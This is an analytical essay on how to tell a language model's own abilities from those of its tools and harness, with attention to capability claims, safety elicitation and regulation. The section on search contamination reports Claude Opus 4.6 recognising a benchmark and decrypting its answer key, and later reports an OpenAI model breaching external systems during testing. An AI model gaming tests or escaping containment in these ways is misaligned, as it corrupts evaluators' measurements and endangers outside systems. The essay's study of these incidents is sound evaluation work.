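The bare model is too narrow a unit, so we need another way to decide which parts of a working system count as the model. Four criteria recur in these arguments: whether a part is inside the weights, whether it was learned or programmed, whether it is general or made for one task, and whether the system would keep the ability if something else replaced that part.

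We can try them on five cases already discussed: long multiplication written out in text, a call to Python, the Lean proof checker, the notes that ARC Prize's standard harness carries from turn to turn, and the Tower of Hanoi strategy that researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini.

| Case | In the weights? | Learned? | General? | Easy to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written multiplication | The skill is, the written lines aren't | Yes | Yes, nobody added it for the task | Yes, with another good model |
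| Python call | Only the skill of writing the program | The program yes, the interpreter no | Yes | Yes, with another programming language |
| Proof checker | No | No | Within formal mathematics | Yes, with another sound checker |
| Retained notes | No | The contents yes, the storage no | Yes | The storage yes, the contents no |
| Human-written strategy | No | No | No | Yes, if the model knows one already |

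The line could be drawn around the weights, which are the easiest part to identify because they are a file. This criterion works well for Python and Lean, which clearly run outside the weights, but badly for text. The partial products in a long multiplication, the saved notes and the human strategy are all outside the weights, yet the network processes them as tokens in its context. If text outside the weights counts as outside help, a model that shows its working is a hybrid system. If it doesn't, a crib sheet is part of the model. To separate the working from the crib sheet, we have to know who wrote the text, which we can't determine from the weights.

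Skills can also move into the weights, as when Meta trained a model to predict what programs do without running them. Similarly, SOAR, the system in *Learning program synthesis with self-improving language models* (2025), searches for Python programs that solve ARC puzzles, then fine-tunes its model on the results. Failed programs are useful for training too, because a program that gives the wrong output for one puzzle is a correct solution to a different puzzle with that output. The model then proposes better programs in the next search, so part of what the earlier search found is now in the weights. The boundary of the weights file is as sharp as before, but an ability that was outside it could be inside it a few months later.

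The line could be drawn between parts that were learned and parts that were programmed, which is closest to what Marcus and Hinton disagree about. By this criterion, the model's written multiplication belongs with the network, since nobody programmed the rule for carrying, while the Python interpreter and Lean's kernel do not. But outside help can also be learned, like the trained judge that selects proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2, and the criterion doesn't separate such help from the model. Part of a model can also be programmed, since an engineer could set some weights by hand so that a network adds numbers. The criterion therefore separates neural from symbolic parts rather than a model from the system around it.

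Chollet's rule for ARC-AGI-3 is based on generality. It allows features that every customer can use and bars those made for the test. A generality criterion excludes the human-written strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, which is useless for any other task. Because it excludes such task-specific help, it is also a sensible guide to whether a score will carry over to other tasks. But Python and harnesses like Codex are general too, so under this criterion alone a coding agent would count as a pure language model. Lean is hard to classify because it covers a vast range of mathematics but has almost no use outside formal reasoning.

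Replacing a tool may suggest whether an ability lies in the model, but the result depends on the tool. If we swap Python for JavaScript, a good model still gets the multiplication right, and several independent programs accepted Alpöge's proof, so no single checker was essential. A model's notes are much harder to replace. A model with notes from a different game would probably play worse than one with no notes.

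Models are replaceable too. A lookup table could replace Gemini in Schuurmans and colleagues' universal computer, and any of a dozen current models could write the line of Python for the multiplication. If the ability belongs only to irreplaceable parts, it belongs to no part. The answer also changes over time, because a model that nobody could replace in 2023 may have many substitutes now. Replaceability therefore measures how scarce a contribution is, which is useful for giving credit, but a common part can still contribute most to the result.

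### Otto's notebook

Philosophers had a similar argument about people long before language models. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They conclude that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and that part of his mind is in the notebook.

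"The Extended Mind" argues that a process in the outside world is part of a person's thinking if it would count as thinking when done in the head. Its examples include long multiplication with pen and paper and the computer game Tetris. Tetris players can turn a falling shape on the screen in about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, whereas imagining the same turn takes about a second. They often turn the shape to find out whether it will fit. A model that runs Python to test a guess before it commits to an argument does something similar.

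A resource must meet certain conditions to count as part of someone's mind. Otto's notebook is always with him, it is easy to consult, he trusts what it says without checking, and he endorsed each entry when he wrote it. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that the last condition is necessary. The notes in ARC Prize's standard harness do well on all four, arguably better than Otto's, because they are in the model's context at every turn and the model wrote them.

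Python meets this standard less well, at least for some models. DeepSeek R1 tended to redo Python's arithmetic in text, so it checked the interpreter's work more than it relied on it as a memory. The same tool could therefore be part of one model's thinking and not another's, depending on how each was trained to use it.

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object to the whole approach. They begin with a joke: why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They argue that a thing can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it, just as nerve cells make muscles contract without being part of the muscles. To know whether a notebook or a pencil is part of somebody's thinking, we need a theory of what makes a process cognitive.

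The joke is a little unfair, because nobody thinks a single brain cell knows that 2 + 2 = 4 either, yet brain cells are part of the mathematician's mind. Clark answered the objection in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, and other philosophers have defended him since. But Adams and Aizawa are right that being connected to a mind isn't enough to make something part of it. A model that searches the web is connected to millions of pages, and it would be unreasonable to count all of them as part of the model.

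They suggest two marks of a cognitive process. One is that it involves representations whose meaning, unlike that of a stop sign, doesn't come from social convention. This mark is little help with AI because it is very controversial whether a language model has such representations. If neither the network nor the interpreter has them, the mark can't distinguish the two.

Their other mark is the kind of processing involved, and this transfers much better. Brains and DVD players both process information, but they do it so differently that no interesting science covers both. A network and an interpreter also differ in kind. When small models multiply wrongly, the answer is usually about the right size, whereas Python either gives the exact product or reports an error. Written working, unlike a calculation sent to Python, is processed by the same network that produced it. This is a reason to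 group written long multiplication with the model and keep Python separate, even when the model relies on both equally.

Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, notes that Adams and Aizawa accept extended cognition as a logical possibility and deny only that it actually happens, based on evidence about human brains and tools such as notebooks. Developers can train a network for months with a code interpreter attached, so AI systems might be better examples of extended cognition than a person with a notebook.

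Clark's recent writing on AI starts from the person rather than the model. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". On this view, the language model has the role of the notebook. In Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis, we could treat Claude as the mind and Lean as its tool, or Alpöge as the mind and both Claude and Lean as tools. Extended cognition gives us a way to decide what to add to a mind, but we have to choose the starting mind ourselves.

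### Eight thousand programs for one puzzle

An argument in June 2024 put these questions to a practical test. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wanted to find out how well GPT-4o could do on the first ARC-AGI test, whose puzzles usually come with three examples. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes a system that works like this:

1. GPT-4o receives the puzzle as images and as text, along with long, handwritten examples of how to reason about such puzzles.
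2. It writes about 5,000 Python programs, each an attempt at the rule.
3. Python runs them on the examples. GPT-4o receives the 12 most promising failures, with the output each one produced, and writes about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. The programs that get every example right vote on the answer, and the system submits up to three answers.

Greenblatt's system solved half of a sample of 100 public puzzles. He first presented this as a record, then added a correction after readers pointed out that an earlier system had done about as well on the public puzzles. On the leaderboard's semi-private puzzles, his system scored 43 percent, according to Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. GPT-4o by itself scored 5 percent.

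Greenblatt also reported how the score rose as he improved the system:

| Version | Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| All prompts together | 5,120 | 37% |
| All prompts, plus corrections | about 8,160 | 50% |

Doubling the number of programs added about three points. He estimated that reaching 50 percent without the correction step would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle with the best prompt and 1.5 million with the first prompt.

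One critic, JWS, had just defended Chollet's doubts about language models in *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* (2024). JWS objected that the solution came from a language model plus Greenblatt's scaffolding plus program search, not from a language model alone, and thought the scaffolding was the hard part.

Greenblatt replied with a parody in which someone who doubts human intelligence predicts that humans will never send a person to the Moon. When a friend mentions 1969, the doubter answers that humans didn't do that, and that humans plus culture plus organisations plus science did. The friend points out that the effort would have failed without the humans, and the doubter says the same is true of the culture and the organisations.

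The parody is a good objection to the idea that outside help cancels a contribution. GPT-4o and the search were both necessary, so the need for search doesn't show that the model did nothing. The parody is also a good objection to JWS's point about which part was hard. Greenblatt spent six days on his system, and he noted that other people had spent hundreds or thousands of years of research time on GPT-4o. In any case, the time spent building a part is a poor measure of what it does.

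But the comparison is weaker in two places. First, humans built their own culture and organisations, whereas GPT-4o did not write its prompts, choose its representation of the grids or decide to vote. A closer comparison would be humans landing on the Moon by following another species' plan. Second, we distinguish what humanity can do from what one person can do. No individual could have reached the Moon alone, and it would be misleading to test one astronaut and report the achievements of NASA. In the same way, "GPT-4o scores 5 percent" and "a system built on GPT-4o scores 43 percent" are both true statements about different things.

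JWS accepted the parody, probably more readily than Greenblatt expected, and remarked that it was close to the theory of the extended mind. JWS made a better argument about prediction. Developers can make a language model larger or train it for longer, but nobody knows how to scale up a hand-built system in the same way, so such a system's score is a poor guide to how capable future language models will be. JWS gave the example of Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, in which a language model is only one component.

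Greenblatt's system was partly open to this objection. It used separate sets of prompts for puzzles where the grid changes size and puzzles where it doesn't. It also rejected any answer identical to the input, because Greenblatt knew that no ARC puzzle has such an answer. Those features would fail any test of generality. Generating programs and running them is a far more general method, and later in 2024 Jeremy Berman used a version of it with a different model. ARC Prize reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 percent alone and 53.6 percent with Berman's system, which wrote at most 500 programs per puzzle.

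A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called 5,000 programs per puzzle "more luck" than reasoning, and wanted to see fewer than 500, with scores competitive with people's. Berman came very close to meeting the first condition but not the second. Pure luck was never a plausible explanation, though. Even a three-by-three grid with ten possible colours per cell has a billion possible versions, so 8,000 random guesses would include the right one about once in 125,000 puzzles.

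A more serious rival explanation is that the result came mostly from search. ARC Prize points out that simple programs had reached up to 50 percent years earlier by trying out combinations of operations. Greenblatt replies that his system had no list of ARC operations to combine. It searched through ordinary Python, where almost every possible program is useless, so he argues that GPT-4o must have been proposing programs fairly close to the right one. This convincingly shows that the model contributed a great deal, but not that it could have found the answer without a way to discard thousands of mistakes.

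Greenblatt also asked doubters what a language model with fairly simple scaffolding would be unable to do. JWS predicted, among other things, that such systems would remain tools for scientists and that new problems would stay difficult for them. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts count against these two predictions, whether we call what wrote them a model or a system.

### What a model knows and what it manages to do

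Some of the help in Greenblatt's system only made the puzzles easier for GPT-4o to perceive. The model could not reliably read the colours in an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12 cells, so Greenblatt also described each grid in text. A person who failed a puzzle because the picture was blurred would not have shown an inability to reason.

Cognitive scientists have a standard distinction for this, between competence and performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) explains that competence usually means the internal knowledge behind an ability, and performance means observable behaviour. Most people can't multiply 4,738 by 6,129 in their heads, but they know how to multiply, and with paper they can show it. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applies the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), asking when a machine's strange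 mistakes reveal a deep difference from people and when they are only superficial.

The distinction helps us classify tools by what they add. Paper lets people use a method they already know, whereas a calculator gives the right product to someone who has never learned to multiply. For a model that can do each step of long multiplication, written working is like paper and Python is more like a calculator. The written grids in Greenblatt's system gave GPT-4o access to the puzzle. The filter did more, because it used Python for most of the task of recognising a correct rule, which is part of solving the puzzle.

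The distinction is also easy to abuse, since anyone can blame any failure on performance and credit the model with a competence it never shows. One safeguard is to give the same help to a much weaker model. Greenblatt expected that GPT-3, which could hardly write code, would have scored almost nothing in his system, so the system did not contain the solutions. By contrast, the ARC-AGI-3 harness that replays human moves would get a perfect score with any model or without one.

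### Do blurred cases matter?

JWS admitted that the lines are probably blurry but still thought they were worth drawing. That is reasonable, because a distinction can have borderline cases and still separate the clear ones. Clark and Chalmers say much the same about beliefs. A file on somebody's computer may be neither clearly part of their mind nor clearly outside it, but this doesn't make Otto's case unclear. Likewise, a model that answers one question in text clearly differs in kind from AlphaGeometry, which has a hand-built deduction engine, however we classify a model with a notebook.

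A single scale from pure models to hybrids would be too simple. MAKER ran no code to work out its moves, but an outside program managed its memory and chose each move by vote. Codex runs code constantly, but its transcript is normally a single stream, not one selected from several. Which of them is purer depends on which of the five senses of "pure" we mean. The answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Is o3 a language model?" depend on this too.

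The line we use should depend on what we want to know. If we want to test a theory about what neural networks can learn, we should separate what the network learned from what people programmed. If we want to predict whether a score will carry over to new problems, it matters more whether the help the network received was general.

Shanahan suggests a different line for deciding whether to trust an answer. He allows that a language model might one day be as accurate as a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules of logic. We could still trust the theorem prover more, because each of its steps follows a valid rule, while we would have to examine the model's internal workings to find out whether its steps did too. By that reasoning, checking a model's proof with Lean would be worthwhile even if the model had never made a mistake.

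## What should a capability claim say about the system tested?

DeepSeek-R1 solved the nine-disk Tower of Hanoi with Python but failed using text alone. Either result supports a useful claim if the claim states the test conditions. Saying only that R1 can, or can't, solve the puzzle is misleading.

### Two faulty inferences

A failure without tools doesn't show that a model can't do the job in practice. R1 failed in all five attempts to write out 511 moves in text, but with an interpreter it produces a perfect list. A company that saw only the failures might reject R1 for planning long sequences of moves. The claim should therefore specify that R1 failed when writing out the moves in text.

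The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model has an ability by itself because it succeeded with tools. The sound claim from Greenblatt's result is that a system built on GPT-4o solved 50 of 100 public ARC puzzles, using about 8,000 programs per puzzle and Python to filter them.

It also takes more evidence to show that a task can't be done than that it can. One working setup is enough to show that some system built on a model can do the task. Showing that no such system can means ruling out every setup, including harnesses nobody has written yet. Failed tests can't prove that, although they are stronger evidence when a skilled tester has tried hard to make the model succeed. Theorems occasionally can rule out every setup, but the known limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass no longer apply once it writes out its steps.

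### Which test for which purpose?

| Purpose | What to test | What to hold fixed or match |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing training methods | Both models in the same simple harness | Tools, token limit and number of attempts |
| Choosing a product | The whole product | The buyer's own tasks and budget |
| Estimating misuse | The strongest system the tester can build | The skill, money and patience of likely attackers |
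| Forecasting | Successive models, in one fixed harness and in the best harness of their time | The tasks |

When a claim compares training methods, testing the models in the same harness removes one difference between them, but that harness can still favour one model. A model that learned to reason with Python may do badly in text alone. The ranking of four Claude models on CORE-Bench also changed with the harness. Comparing models in at least two harnesses, one without tools, is therefore safer.

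A buyer has little reason to care which part of a product does the work. Cost matters more, including the cost of failures. Suppose product A completes 60 percent of jobs at $1 each, and product B completes 75 percent at $10 each. A benchmark that reports only success rates would rank B higher, but which product is cheaper depends on the cost of a failure. If a person has to spend $20 worth of time on every failed job, A costs an average of $9 per job and B costs $15. If a failure costs $100, A costs $41 and B costs $35.

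Forecasters need scores from both a fixed harness and the best harness of the time, because models and harnesses improve at different speeds. Scores from the fixed harness show how much the models have improved, while scores from the best harness show what people could do with them. A forecast based only on the fixed harness will miss improvements to harnesses after a model's release.

### Why safety testers look for the best performance

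If a safety test overestimates a model, the company takes some unnecessary precautions, but if it underestimates the model, the company may release something dangerous without adequate safeguards. Safety testers therefore try to find out the most a model can do with good tools, a good harness and plenty of attempts, which they call elicitation.

Suppose a model produces a working cyberattack in 2 percent of its attempts. A tester who makes 20 attempts has a 67 percent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 200 has a 98 percent chance of at least one. The attacker often doesn't need a separate verifier, because gaining access to the target shows that the attack worked.

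Companies have missed simple ways to improve performance when testing their models. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public record of changes to its safety policy that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts) (Anthropic, 2026). It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated performance.

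In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied five kinds of additions: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of selecting answers, and ways of generating data for further training. For each addition, they estimated how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most matched more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase. When an addition required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

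These figures come from a review of published results and predate reasoning models. Newer measurements, such as those by Epoch AI and ARC Prize, are mostly in benchmark points and vary too much to give a single updated figure. But a cheap change outside the weights can still matter as much as a new model.

This creates a problem for rules based on training. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment whenever a model's effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the methods, had grown fourfold. An addition that helps as much as a fivefold increase in training compute could have an effect of that size without any new pretraining. But the policy also required an assessment after six months of accumulated improvements of this kind.

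### What the companies' policies require

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counts twelve AI developers with published safety policies. The policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ a good deal in how much they include about tools.

The most specific is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. It aims to estimate everything a determined attacker could get out of a model. Testers are supposed to use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound because scaffolds keep improving. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

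Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers similarly aim to use suitable scaffolding and extra computation so that they also assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. The framework warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company does in its tests. It makes an exception for AI research, because Google doesn't expect anyone else to try harder in that area. For AI research, Google may also use evidence of how much AI has sped up its own work.

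Google uses the difference between model and system in deciding how closely to guard a model's weights. It expects any large acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". A thief who took only the weights would therefore gain less, and Google counts this against the most burdensome security measures at that level of capability. The argument is reasonable for a company's internal data and working methods, which are hard to copy. It is weaker for the harness, since mini-SWE-agent's main loop is only about 100 lines long.

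Anthropic's policy has become less specific about testing over time. The 2023 version set aside 1 percent of compute for elicitation. The 2024 version instead required Anthropic to match the efforts that adversaries would probably make, because the company had found that specific methods can become outdated. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires a public Risk Report every three to six months, with the results of capability evaluations for each model it covers. It has no explicit rule about which tools or harness those evaluations must use. Anthropic can still test with the best tools available, but outsiders have no written standard to compare its tests with.

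### When the search engine finds the answers

Giving a model tools makes a test more realistic, but it can also ruin the test. A model with web search may find the questions and answers online.

In 2025, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI reported that on Humanity's Last Exam and two other tests, search agents found a copy of the test with its answers for about 3 percent of the questions. The copies were on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, and some agents wrote in their reasoning that they had found the answer there. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percent. That would change the overall score by less than half a point, so leaks on this scale can't explain the gaps of 5 to 13 points between scores with and without tools, although the researchers looked for copies on only one site.

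A stronger model may look for the answers deliberately. In March 2026, Anthropic reported two such cases on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the possibility that it was being tested, identified the test, found the encrypted answers and wrote code to decrypt them. Encryption kept ordinary searches from revealing the answers, but a model that could also run programs could decrypt them.

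*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage, all of which can occur in one attempt. At the mildest level, the search results include web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's number. At the next, the agent finds material about the question that narrows down the possible answers. At the most severe, it finds the answer itself, and the task becomes lookup rather than reasoning.

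Testers usually guard against leaks in training data by writing new questions after a model's training has ended. A model with search can still find those questions if somebody later posts them online. Testers can block known sites, keep the questions private or read the transcripts for signs of copying. Each method can miss something, so a score with search is more informative when reported next to one without it.

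Tools can also let a test affect the outside world. eWeek reports that an unreleased OpenAI model got into external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI responded by tightening its network access controls and pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Testers who want to see the most a model can do therefore need better containment than those who test it in text alone.

### Where the law draws the line

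The EU's 2024 AI Act defines models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model is one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and can become part of many other systems. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. According to the act's preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

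This distinction separates the company that provides a model from the companies that build on it, which makes sense for a law that has to assign duties. Like Shanahan's distinction between a bare model and the product around it, it does not separate pure language models from hybrids.

The act's strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Suppose a model was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a new harness improves its performance on some task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. On that task, the system performs like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but the presumption still doesn't apply. The European Commission can designate such a model anyway, and the model's access to tools is one of the criteria it may consider.

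The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one voluntary way to comply with these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the part on elicitation. Companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both what malicious users could manage and how the companies expect people to use the model. Examples include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and extra computation. Although the legal duty belongs to the provider of the model, the test therefore has to cover the model with tools.

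California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also defines its scope by the model. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, companies must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks but have flexibility in how they implement safety measures. Some of the risks in the law can arise only in a system. One is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which is possible only if something executes the text the model writes.

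OpenAI relies on compute thresholds like these in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, but not in its Preparedness Framework, which covers its own safety decisions.

### When the harness changes and the weights don't

Suppose a company, without changing a model's weights, releases a new harness that doubles the model's success rate at hacking. Whether anyone has to test the model again depends on which rules apply.

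OpenAI's framework could require a new assessment when an existing model gets a new harness, because it covers new agentic systems that substantially increase what AI can do and significant new features for existing models. Google DeepMind usually checks for new capabilities at the end of a post-training run, which adding a harness doesn't involve. Google also treats all versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, so a base model and the reasoning model made from it can count as one. However, its monitoring after release could reveal the change. Anthropic would cover the model in its next regular report, but its policy ties earlier updates to more capable models and doesn't mention harnesses.

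Under the EU's Code, a provider may have to update its safety report on a model when the model is given new tools. But if another company builds the harness, the Commission's guidelines don't normally make that company responsible for the model, because the threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute and writing a harness uses none. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model and leaves it to large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide what qualifies.

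The hardest case is a private harness, since the developer may never learn that it exists. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that a wide range of people could improve a model after its release. Developers can't test every private harness, so they have to leave a margin for future improvements when they first assess a model.

### What to report

Most of these problems would be easier to handle if every published result stated six things:

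1. Model version, including the reasoning setting.
2. Tools, including any limits on web access.
3. Harness, including how it manages the context.
4. Attempts and selection: how many there were, and who or what chose the answer.
5. Budget, in tokens and in money.
6. Human help, from writing hints to choosing among results.

A recent claim about cybersecurity meets only part of this standard. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with "the right tools and access", the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that in expert-led testing, Astra found flaws in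 a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits.

| Item | What the sentence tells us |
|---|---|
| Model version | Astra, but no reasoning setting |
| Tools | "The right tools", without naming them |
| Harness | Nothing |
| Attempts and selection | Nothing |
| Budget | Nothing |
| Human help | Nobody guided each step |

The sentence avoids the second faulty inference because it attributes the ability to a model with tools. But "can find" would be true whether Astra succeeded in one attempt in two or one in 10,000, and that difference matters a lot to an attacker with a limited budget.

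The wording on human help is also looser than OpenAI's own standard. Under the Preparedness Framework, a "tool-augmented model" can reach the Critical level by finding and developing such exploits "without human intervention". If experts had chosen promising targets and thrown out false alarms, the claim that nobody guided each step could still be true, but it would be harder to say that nobody intervened. Although the long system card that accompanied Astra is a better place for such detail than an opening sentence, most people will repeat the opening sentence.

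OpenAI has a good reason to keep some details private, since a full description of the harness could help attackers build one. The company could still state the number of attempts, the cost of each success and what the experts did without explaining how the exploits worked.
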